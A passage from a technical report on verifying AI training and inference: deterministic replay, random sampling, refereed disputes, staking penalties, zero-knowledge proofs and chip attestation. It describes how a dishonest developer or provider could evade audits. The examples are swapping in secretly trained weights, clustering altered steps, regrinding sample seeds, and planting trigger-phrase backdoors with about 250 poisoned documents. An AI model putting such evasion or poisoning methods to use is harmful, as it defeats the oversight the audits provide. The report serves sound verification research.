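A verifier can replay a training run much more easily with the same hardware as the developer. *DASH* reports that a deterministic setting can reduce the throughput of attention by up to 37.9%, but better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* reports that using deterministic kernels changed the time for a complete training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by at most 0.5%. Run-to-run determinism is practical even for very large models. DeepSeek uses deterministic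 kernels throughout the training of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as minimal.

Deterministic training software does not by itself let a verifier replay a run with fewer GPUs or a different arrangement of them. Xin notes that NVIDIA's training library, Megatron Core, guarantees identical results only if the GPU arrangement stays the same. Open-1B's replay avoids this restriction by imitating the original cluster, but the model was small enough for each GPU to calculate whole sums for its own examples. Larger models also need to split individual layers or long texts between GPUs, and a replay would have to imitate those divisions too.

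CertiSum, the method for exact 4-bit training, gives the same results under several of these ways of dividing the work. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and changed the arrangement every 40. They started with one GPU, then used four that split the batch, two that split each text, four that split each layer, and finally two that split the batch. The losses, weights and optimizer state exactly matched those of runs on one GPU. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the loss began to differ at the first step after the first change, and the difference reached 4.2%. CertiSum added far less overhead than RepOps, but the tests covered only dense models and at most four GPUs.

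Model size is a separate difficulty. Open-1B's weights and optimizer state take up 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes, which fits on many single GPUs. In the same format, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 16 terabytes, so replaying even one step would need a cluster or a lot of slow copying to and from disk. Saving 810 checkpoints of that size would take about 13 petabytes. The time a single GPU needs to replay a step also grows with the number of GPUs used in training. If a step occupies 10,000 GPUs for 10 seconds, one GPU of the same speed needs about 28 hours to repeat it.

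### Mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token and is trained on it. Xin found that runs first diverged at these near-ties. Models trained on different arrangements of processors ended up with 92% of their routing decisions different from those in the original run. Their final predictions differed 80% as much as they would with a new random seed, compared with 12% for a dense model trained in FP32. Xin's models had at most 117 million parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

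Near-ties between experts' scores make a tolerance harder to set, because a tiny difference in a score can cause a large difference in an expert's gradient. They do not affect an exact replay, in which both sides calculate identical scores and choose the same experts. But a replay does need a record of any rule that depends on the cluster. For example, many training programs limit how many tokens an expert may accept and apply the limit on each machine separately. A verifier who applied the limit to the whole batch would be following a different training procedure, even if their arithmetic were exact.

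Reinforcement learning adds another source of differences, because the model writes much of its own training data. A complete replay must reproduce the model's answers and their scores as well as the updates. Developers are already working to make the program that writes the answers agree exactly with the one that calculates the updates. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this on Google's TPU chips. *Detent* (2026), a paper on batch-invariant inference, lists four other projects that have made the two programs match bit for bit.

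Even when the two programs agree, the whole run may not be repeatable, because many systems keep generating answers while training continues. Timing can then determine which version of the weights produces an answer and which update uses it. The developer can record both, along with the answers and their scores. A verifier could then replay the updates from the recorded answers, as in ordinary training, and separately check a sample of the answers as inference claims.

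## How much to recompute and how to settle a dispute

How large a sample of the prover's work a verifier should check depends on the kind of cheating. A service that uses a cheaper model for one request in a thousand creates many false records, and a modest sample will probably include one. A developer who alters a single training step creates only one false record. Random checks will usually miss it, so the verifier has to repeat nearly all the work to find it reliably.

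### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose that a fraction p of the prover's records are false, that the verifier recomputes k records chosen at random, and that recomputing a false record always exposes it. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a true record. The chance that all k checks do so is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya applies this formula to a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the prover about 96% of the time.

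The formula does not include the total number of records, because a random check has a 0.1% chance of finding a false record whether 10 out of 10,000 are false or a million out of a billion. The total matters slightly when the sample covers much of it, because the verifier never checks the same record twice. With 10,000 records, 3,200 checks cover almost a third of them, and the chance of finding at least one false record rises to 98%.

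Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. If a prover misreports a fraction p of its records, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3/p checks, which is 3,000 if it misreports 0.1% of records and 30,000 if it misreports 0.01%. These checks can be spread over time if the cheating continues. If a prover misreports 0.01% of its records every day, 3,200 daily checks have only a 27% chance of catching it on any one day, but a 99.99% chance over 30 days. Sampling therefore works well against a covert adversary that cheats in bulk, since finding one false record is enough to expose it.

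### Committing before the draw

The verifier must choose the sample after the prover has committed to its records. A prover who knew the choice in advance could run the declared model for those requests and one that needs less compute for the rest. A missing record has to count as a failed check, or the prover could claim to have lost any false records.

The prover must also be unable to influence which records are sampled, so the verifier should supply fresh random numbers for choosing the sample after receiving the commitment. If the Merkle root of the records were the seed instead, the prover could work out the sample before publishing the root. If the sample included a false record, the prover could change some irrelevant detail to get a new root, and therefore a new sample. With a 4% chance of escaping detection each time, it would need about 25 attempts on average, each requiring little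 more than some hashing.

Once the verifier has the commitments, it can wait before choosing what to recompute. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording everything and checking random samples later. The verifier could then check old records with better software, so a prover would have to worry about checks that nobody has written yet.

### One altered step

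When the number of false records is fixed, the number of checks needed grows with the total number of records. Open-1B's training run had 80,957 steps. If the record of one step were false, checking 3,200 steps at random would have about a 4% chance (3,200/80,957) of including it. A 95% chance would require checking 76,910 steps, nearly the whole run.

| Altered steps, scattered among 80,957 | Chance that 3,200 random checks include at least one |
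|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 250 | Over 99.99% |

These figures assume the verifier can start from any step. Open-1B's full state is available only for every hundredth step, so a verifier who picked 3,200 scattered steps would have to replay about three-quarters of the run to reach them. Replaying 32 whole intervals of 100 steps takes much less computation and still has a 4% chance of including a single altered step. However, it is worse at finding altered steps that are close together. If 50 altered steps all fell in one interval, the chance of replaying any of them would be 4%, instead of the 87% chance with scattered steps.

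Researchers have known about this weakness for some time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that a verifier rerun only selected segments of a training run. Choi and colleagues accepted that any check that uses much less computing power than training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. They also pointed out that a government that reran everything would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

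A few data points can do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

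The chance that sampling would catch such an attack depends on how the prover spreads the documents across training steps. If 250 undeclared documents fell in 250 different steps, 3,200 checks would almost certainly find one of those steps. The prover could instead put all 250 in one typical Open-1B step, where they would take up 9% of the tokens at an average of 1,680 tokens each. Doing so might make the attack less effective, because Souly and colleagues found that attacks with more poisoned examples per batch needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take several steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but they did not establish how many.

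A prover who controls the whole run could, without poisoning any documents, train a different model in secret and swap in its weights at one step. Every step before and after the swap would replay perfectly, so a single false record could hide an entire undeclared training run. A verifier with access to the saved weights can guard against crude swaps with little computation by looking for unusually large changes between checkpoints and replaying those intervals first. A small edit that adds a backdoor would not stand out this way.

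Donaghy and colleagues cite backdoors as a reason not to rely on probabilistic checks, and propose instead that many auditors together check every step of Open-1B. The auditors have to coordinate, because 80,957 checks of randomly chosen steps would cover only about 63% of the run, with many checks repeating the same steps.

### The cost of sampled inference checks

Cankaya estimates how many ordinary processors a verifier would need to check a sample of a language model's answers every day. The estimate assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, so the total is

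2 × 100 billion × number of tokens.

The lower estimate uses averages from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In late 2025, its average request had a prompt of about 5,400 tokens and an answer of about 600. The upper estimate uses a larger sample and much longer texts. The processor is AMD's EPYC 9965, which can perform about 27 trillion FP32 operations per second. Cankaya assumes it sustains 60% of that speed.

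| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Batches checked per day | 50 | 500 |
| Requests checked, at 64 per batch | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per request | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 640 × 10¹⁸ |
| Processors, according to Cankaya | About 3 | About 275 |
| Processors with at least tenfold emulation overhead | 30 or more | 2,750 or more |

The figure of 275 processors is too low for the stated assumptions. It corresponds to processors running at full theoretical speed. At 60% of that speed, the verifier would need about 457 processors, or at least 4,570 with the emulation overhead. The formula also omits the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which can be substantial for texts of 100,000 tokens.

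The overhead may be more than tenfold. Hawkeye, the simulator by Badash and colleagues, ran at only about 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, even the lower estimate works out to about 15,000 of the Apple processors used in the test. A 192-core server processor and better-optimized software would reduce that number, but nobody has shown that they would reduce it to 30.

A verifier with the prover's type of GPU would need far less hardware. The smaller sample would take an A100 about three and a half hours at peak speed, although the model would need several GPUs to fit in memory. In either case, the sample is tiny compared with the work it checks. The smaller sample is about one hundred-thousandth of the computation such a model would need to process the roughly two trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

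Another weakness of the estimate is that it treats 50 batches of 64 requests as 3,200 independent checks. That is reasonable if the false records are scattered, but a prover could misreport whole batches. If 0.1% of batches were entirely false, 50 random batches would have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including one. Drawing 3,200 requests, each from a different batch, would restore the 96% chance. An emulator should be able to do this with little extra arithmetic, since it needs only the size of each batch, not the content of the other requests.

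### Verde's search for the first disagreement

Another way to check a computation is to have two parties each do all of it and investigate only if their results differ. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), the idea of a weak verifier who relies on competing provers goes back to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later developed it into a protocol for ordinary computer programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in *Verde*.

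In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two trainers. If they return the same hash, the client accepts the result. Otherwise, a referee looks for the first operation where the two computations differ. Both trainers started from the same weights, so such an operation must exist, and at least one of them must have made an error or cheated there. The referee only has to recompute that operation, so the client can act as referee even without enough computing power to train the model.

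The search first looks for the earliest training step where the trainers' results differ. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The trainers send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints, which match up to step 4,800 but differ at step 5,200. Both trainers rerun those 400 steps and hash their state every 20 steps. If these hashes match up to step 4,960 but differ at step 4,980, the trainers rerun those 20 steps and hash their state after every step, which identifies the first step with different results. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run.

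With N checkpoints at each level, the repeated share of a run is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

This is under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100, but more checkpoints need more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model in FP32 needs a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. These figures cover only the weights, and saving the optimizer state as well would triple them.

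Hashing every step from the start would avoid the reruns, but each hash takes time. Hashing the full state of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on an Apple laptop chip. At that speed, 20 hashes take five minutes and 8,000 take 33 hours.

The referee then searches within the disputed step. Each trainer lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each one. These lists form the Merkle trees whose roots the trainers sent earlier, so neither trainer can change its account at this stage. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and settles the dispute according to the kind of difference:

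- If the trainers list different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the model that the client specified.
- If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. This is either the starting checkpoint, where a Merkle proof shows the correct hash, or an earlier operation on which both trainers agree.
- If they list the same inputs but different outputs, the referee recomputes the operation.

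Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation, a matrix multiplication in attention, can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

Other designs narrow disputes to different units. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes OPML, which translates the disputed part of a program into low-level instructions for checking. A protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) narrows the dispute to a single neuron. The parties reveal the numbers and weights that feed into it, and the referee repeats one sum. Yao and colleagues' TAO also searches for a single operator but accepts small differences.

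### What Verde guarantees

In refereed delegation, the referee always accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. This holds for any number of trainers, since the referee can settle disputes between two trainers at a time. It also holds if a dishonest trainer alters only one of 80,957 steps, because the honest trainer has computed every step. Random sampling would probably miss that one step.

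If no trainer is honest, the referee may accept a false result. When all the trainers give different answers, the referee can prove all but one wrong, but the remaining answer is also wrong. When they all give the same false answer, there is no dispute for the referee to check. The client therefore needs trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault. Arun and colleagues warn, for instance, against trainers who use the same outside data centre.

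This approach requires at least one extra training run. Arun and colleagues put the total compute at less than ten times that of an ordinary run, including the slowdown from RepOps. With the slowdown they measured for a small Llama model, two trainers would use about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run, but with Open-1B's slowdown they would use roughly 10 to 14 times as much. If both trainers and the referee used the same type of GPU with deterministic kernels, the total could be little more than double. The second trainer also needs the training data and the code, which a company may not want to share.

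### Why the referee needs identical bits

The protocol assumes that two honest trainers always get bitwise identical results. Otherwise, the referee could rule against an honest trainer. For example, if one honest trainer used an A100 and another an H100, their results would soon differ, and a referee with an H100 would rule against the trainer with the A100.

Rounding differences between GPUs could also hide cheating. Suppose an honest trainer uses an A100, while a dishonest one uses an H100 and alters step 5,000. Rounding would probably make their results differ at the first step. The referee looks only for the first difference, so it would rule on that and never examine step 5,000. A referee with an H100 would accept the dishonest trainer's model.

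Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps along with the protocol. Trainers with the same type of GPU could use ordinary deterministic kernels instead, if the referee also has that type of GPU or can emulate it.

### EigenAI's deposits and penalties

*EigenAI* describes a service that adds a financial penalty to this kind of dispute. The operators who run the models put up a deposit and lose it if they return a false answer. The deposits come through EigenLayer, which lets people who have already pledged money to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge it to other services as well.

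A client's request specifies the model, the GPU type, the software versions and the random seed. The operator runs the request, signs a receipt that contains hashes of the request and answer, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of the request and answer. The answer becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set period, so most answers don't need to be recomputed.

Anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to rerun a request. This "light audit" takes little compute but carries no penalty. In a full challenge, a committee of verifiers reruns the request, and each member votes on whether its output matches the operator's byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds report a match, the operator loses its deposit, and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

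As *EigenAI* states, one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the penalty depends on the verifiers' vote. The design assumes that verifiers with at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest. Dishonest verifiers with just over a third of the votes could make an honest operator lose its deposit. Verde needs only one honest trainer, because its referee recomputes the disputed operation instead of counting votes.

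The financial argument compares the gain from cheating, G, with the deposit, S. If π is the probability that a challenge exposes a false answer, the operator's expected gain is

(1 − π)G − πS.

This is negative when π is greater than G/(G + S). For a gain of $1,000 and a deposit of $100,000, a 1% probability is enough to make cheating unprofitable. For a gain of $10 million and a deposit of $1 million, the probability has to be above about 91%. Deposits and random audits can deter an operator who saves a little on each request, but they are much weaker against a single very profitable lie. In some uses that *EigenAI* proposes, such as settling insurance claims, the party that loses from a false answer has a strong reason to challenge it, which makes π higher. Nobody has the same motive when a service secretly uses a cheaper model and the answers still look reasonable.

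Like Verde, the scheme depends on results being identical bit for bit. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every hash matched, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. Each request therefore has to specify one GPU type, which the verifiers must also use. The deterministic software increased inference time by about 1.8%. This is far less than the increase from SGLang's deterministic mode, but the tests used different software and workloads.

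An automatic penalty also assumes that every mismatch is the operator's fault. During testing, EigenAI's developers found that faulty memory had made some results vary, and they now require memory that corrects its own errors. Cankaya would treat a failed rerun as a reason to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault, an error in the declared settings or a false claim. A record that is missing or does not match its hash would count as a failure straight away.

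If a fault in the verifier's rerun caused the mismatch, a second rerun will match the prover's result. If a memory error changed an honest prover's original result, no rerun will match it, including the prover's own. The two sides could agree to excuse a small number of such mismatches, but a prover could then hide that many false records among them.

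## Proofs and secure hardware in place of recomputation

To rerun a computation, a verifier's machine needs the prover's inputs. A company's inputs include its model weights and, for a training claim, its training data, which may be its most valuable secrets. The two sides could put the machine in a guarded room, but two other methods let the prover keep its secrets on its own machines. A zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier mathematical evidence that the result is correct. With hardware attestation, the chip that ran the computation signs a statement about what it ran.

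### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

The prover first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it proves that it knows weights W that match the commitment and satisfy f(W, x) = y, where x is the prompt and y the answer. The verifier learns that this is true and nothing more about W. A prover has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim. Checking the proof takes much less work than running the model and does not require the weights.

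Checking can take so little computation because a random test can replace most of the arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. Computing the product takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n². If C is wrong, the two will rarely agree.

Rounding breaks this test, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Even single numbers with three significant digits show the problem. Let A = 1.23 and B = 4.56, so an honest prover reports C = 5.61. With r = 3:

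A(Br) = 1.23 × 13.7 → 16.9

Cr = 5.61 × 3 → 16.8

Rounding can make a proof system's test reject an honest result. Proof systems avoid rounding by using whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and any result that reaches p wraps around to 0. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. If p were 7, for example, 3 + 5 would equal 1, and a prover could pass off a 1 as an 8. Sable therefore includes a proof that no step can wrap. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

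Most systems therefore prove what an integer version of the model computed. Sable's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the same next token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. The integer model is good enough to use, but the provider also has to serve it to customers, as with tritify.

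### Proofs of inference

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove how a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated the test with the public code and a different GPU, proving 32 layers took about 25 minutes.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using FlashProve to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model. The last column of the table gives the time per token divided by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The GPUs differ, so better methods account for only part of the improvement.

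| System | Model | GPU | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token, per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 0.7 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, 16 billion active | H100 | 110 | 0.6 |

FlashProve generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is faster because it processes 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so each batch takes nearly four minutes. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

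By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token and shows that it was the integer model's top choice after the preceding text. Another setting checks every token in an answer, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling. Anthropic's team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match.

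Sable covers every token of an answer, including random sampling from an agreed seed. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a company's secret weights after about 20,000 answers, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve uses 70–95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is too much to prove every answer. Proving a random sample of one answer in 1,000 would raise the provider's GPU time by only 7–9.5%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples within an answer by proving only some of the model's layers, and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

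### Proofs that allow for rounding

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project, keeps the provider's ordinary floating-point software. The server commits to its intermediate results, and the proof shows that a random sample of operations was correct to within a rounding tolerance. Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so errors do not build up from one operation to the next. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication and related operations exceeded the tolerances.

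The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, weighted by the work each part takes, is wrong. The probability that 105 random samples all miss the wrong part is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The prover's commitments determine the samples, so a cheater can try repeatedly, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of success is only about 2⁻⁴¹. Guaranteeing detection when only a tenth of the computation is wrong requires 691 samples, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as compressing all the weights, make most of the computation wrong. A provider that did all the work and then altered a few tokens could escape detection, and Song excludes that case from the guarantee.

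*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes a theoretical approach that builds rounding into the proof system. It sets two limits on the distance between a claimed output and the exact one. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within the smaller limit and almost always rejects any claim beyond the larger one. In the paper's analysis, the number of bits that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so a deep network might need much more precision than the 16 bits most models use.

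### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover the backward pass and the weight update at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on a small image classifier. VeriLoRA has the fastest result for a large language model, at about 250 seconds per step on an A100 for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. At 250 seconds per step, one GPU would need 234 days to prove as many steps as Open-1B's training run had.

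Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer prove the finished model's score on test texts. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor picks the texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proofs of the main operations took 131 seconds in total, regardless of how long training had lasted. This would help an auditor check a claim about the model's abilities, but it gives no evidence about the data or computing power used in training.

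### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could cover the largest training runs if the trainer reran the disputed steps itself and proved only a sample of the results. Their preprint, from June 2026, describes a design with four stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a detailed description of a training step.
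2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of internal numbers in each layer at every step. The auditor's devices hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a record of a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step, and the trainer repeats it from saved weights.
4. The trainer proves that the repeated numbers match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of them follows from the declared calculation.

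The third stage requires run-to-run determinism. The auditor never sees the numbers or the model's design.

The proof would imitate floating-point arithmetic by treating each number's sign, exponent and digits as whole numbers, rather than converting the model to integers. This takes about 90 elementary equations for every multiplication and addition. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, proving one sampled step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. That covers only some of the step's operations, and proving all of them at the same speed would take about 170 years.

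The test samples 4,605 entries from the result of each matrix multiplication. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰, but if only one in a million is wrong, that chance rises to 99.5%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present the design as checking the computation the GPU actually performed, but the arithmetic they describe does not match an H100's. It adds products one at a time and rounds each sum to the nearest value, whereas an H100's tensor cores add 16 products at once and cut off the extra digits. As described, the proof would fail for many results that an H100 computed honestly. The arithmetic models that Khattak and Mikaitis and others recovered could probably fix this, and the preprint lists chip-specific arithmetic as an open problem.

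The estimated overhead is 2–10% of the cost of training. Most of it comes from determinism, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%, and the proofs about 0.3%. Splitting layers across GPUs would add more overhead, because the best deterministic method tested for adding the GPUs' results reduced communication speed by 64%.

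Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept of the design is possible in about three years. It would need network devices that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second or, in early versions, network cards that attest to their own software. The design does not need custom AI chips, which they expect to take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

The preprint lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The first target is a model with only a million parameters, and failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. Other problems include matching network traffic to the model's internal numbers and observing traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several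 data centres.

Distinguishing hardware faults from deliberate changes is another open problem. At the published rates, faults would silently corrupt a run of ten million GPU-hours between 100 and 1,000 times.

### Attestation by the chip

A chip that supports attestation holds a secret signing key, and its maker certifies the matching public key. When a program starts, the chip hashes the code. It then signs the hash together with a random number from the verifier. The random number prevents the prover from reusing an old signature. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate.

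By itself, the chip's signed statement shows only which code the chip loaded. To link the code to a model and its data, the program can hash everything it reads and writes and include those hashes in the statement. For a training step, the statement would link the hash of the program to the hashes of the starting weights, the data and the resulting weights. The statements for successive steps would form a chain that covers the whole run. Nobody would have to repeat the run, and the weights and data would stay on the prover's machines.

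Attestation works even if the arithmetic is not repeatable, because the verifier does not compare two results. The program can use atomic additions and any kernels. But the verifier still has to know what the program does. If the verifier inspects the source code, it must be able to compile that code into the same bytes as the prover did, or its hash will not match the signed one.

The verifier also has to trust the chip. Song objects that attestation moves trust to the maker's keys and software, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets from leaking through side effects such as timing. Attestation also works only on chips that support it. Researchers have broken such protections on several makers' processors, in some cases with physical access to the machine. Makers can fix some flaws with updates, but a prover who owns the machines has the physical access that some of these attacks require.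 The prover could then use a stolen key to sign false statements that look the same as real ones.

A government might reasonably fear that a chip maker in a rival country would certify false keys if that country's government told it to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a handful of companies control the relevant designs, and they argue that international verification cannot depend on any one company's supply chain.

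| | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | Its own machine and software | The mathematics and the checking software | The chip maker, its keys and software, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| What the prover reveals | Weights and inputs, to the machine that reruns the work | The claim, and in many systems the model's design | Hashes, and the program if the verifier inspects it |
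| Cost | About as much computing as the part checked, and far more with emulation | 70–95 times normal GPU time for inference with FlashProve; no proof yet of a full training run for a large language model | No rerun, but every machine needs suitable chips |
| Need for exact arithmetic | Yes, unless the verifier accepts a tolerance | Yes in most systems, usually with an integer version of the model | No |

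## What a matching result proves in an audit

If nobody can repeat a training run, an auditor cannot be sure that a model's weights came from the stated data and code. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) described this as a general weakness of AI audits, and Open-1B has since removed it for one small model. But a successful rerun shows only that one program f, given one input x, produces the output y. Auditors usually care about a broader claim, such as "customers get the model that passed the safety tests" or "the company trained this model only on licensed text".

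Getting from "the rerun matched" to "the claim is true" takes five premises:

1. The prover fixed the record when it did the work.
2. The claim specifies the whole computation.
3. No other computation would plausibly give the same result.
4. The verifier's own machine and software are sound.
5. The declared work is all the work.

Some claims need only a few of these. A customer who wants to check that an answer really is the model's doesn't need to know about hidden jobs, but a regulator who limits a company's total training is concerned mainly with them.

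### Fixing the record in time

A provider might advertise a full-size model but serve a compressed one to save money. If it has to commit to every answer before the auditor draws a sample, it can be sure of passing only by running the full model on every request, which eliminates the savings.

A provider with a different motive, such as slanting answers on political topics, might accept that expense. It could record the full model's answers and send customers something else. The records would pass every check because they would be genuine outputs of the declared model. To rule this out, the auditor has to check that the records match what customers received. Customers can keep signed receipts of the kind EigenAI's operators issue, or the auditor can send requests from ordinary accounts and look for the answers in the records.

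Aguirre and Millet raised the related problem that a provider could have one model certified and then deploy another. If the hash of the weights recorded by the safety testers matches the one in the provider's records, and reruns of a sample of customers' answers match the originals, then the customers in the sample got the model that the testers examined.

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the record could be much older. An auditor who also needs an earliest date can issue a fresh random number and have the developer derive the starting weights and the data order from it. If the auditor issues the number on 4 January and the whole run later replays correctly, the run cannot have started before 4 January. Hashes the developer publishes during training give a latest date for each step.

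### Specifying the whole computation

Some inputs are easy to overlook. By default, Python computes a different hash for the same text each time a program starts. Software that used this hash to shuffle its training data would produce a new order on every launch. Donaghy and colleagues avoided the problem by hashing the name of each data source with SHA-256 instead. Their software also joins documents into one stream and cuts it into windows of equal length, so a saved position in the data has to include any text that has not yet filled a window.

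Leaving out a detail like this usually makes an honest rerun fail, so the prover has a good reason to find it. An omission that still allows a match is more dangerous. For example, a developer could supply a checkpoint and list all the data used since then, and every step would replay perfectly, ending in the released weights. The verifier still couldn't tell from the replay where the checkpoint came from. It could be the product of months of undeclared training, a copy of another company's model or a model with a backdoor.

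The remedy is to trace the training record back to starting weights that can be regenerated from a random seed. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can do this only if that developer kept suitable records. Otherwise the auditor can verify only that the final weights came from a particular checkpoint and dataset. Training on text written by another model raises the same problem, because the text can pass on traits of a model that the record does not cover.

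### The frozen-stack objection

Some engineers doubt that a company could specify its computations fully enough for exact replay. Replay depends on the machine-learning framework, the mathematics libraries, the communication software, the compiler, every custom kernel and the programs that prepare the data. If any of these behaves differently between runs, the replay can fail. Some operations have no deterministic version, chip makers keep much of their code secret, and any update can change the exact output without warning. On this view, a company would have to freeze its entire software stack or retest it after every change. These requirements would slow harmless and forbidden work alike, giving companies an incentive to move serious work to machines that nobody monitors.

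For inference, the objection is fairly weak. Cankaya found that unmodified inference programs already repeat their results when the setup stays the same, and DeepSeek made its kernels deterministic for its own purposes. A company can also keep updating its software if it archives each version and records which jobs used it, because the verifier needs only the version that ran a particular job. Old hardware may be harder to keep, because a rerun several years later needs the same type of GPU or an exact emulator.

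The objection is stronger for training. Open-1B shows that a team can control the whole stack, from the data loader to the communication between machines, but its developers wrote much of that software as custom code, and it ran five to seven times slower than PyTorch. DeepSeek's deterministic training kernels have much less overhead, but an outsider would also need the data and checkpoints to replay a run. A large laboratory also runs many small experiments whose code changes constantly, and nobody has demonstrated exact replay across all of them.

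Automatic tests could reduce the work of revalidation. The software could run the first few steps of every job twice and compare the hashes, which would add almost no computation to a run of 80,000 steps. This would detect an update that made a common operation nondeterministic, but not a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps. Exact replay therefore looks realistic for a company's few largest training runs, where the code is fairly stable, but much less realistic for its other jobs.

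### Other computations that would match

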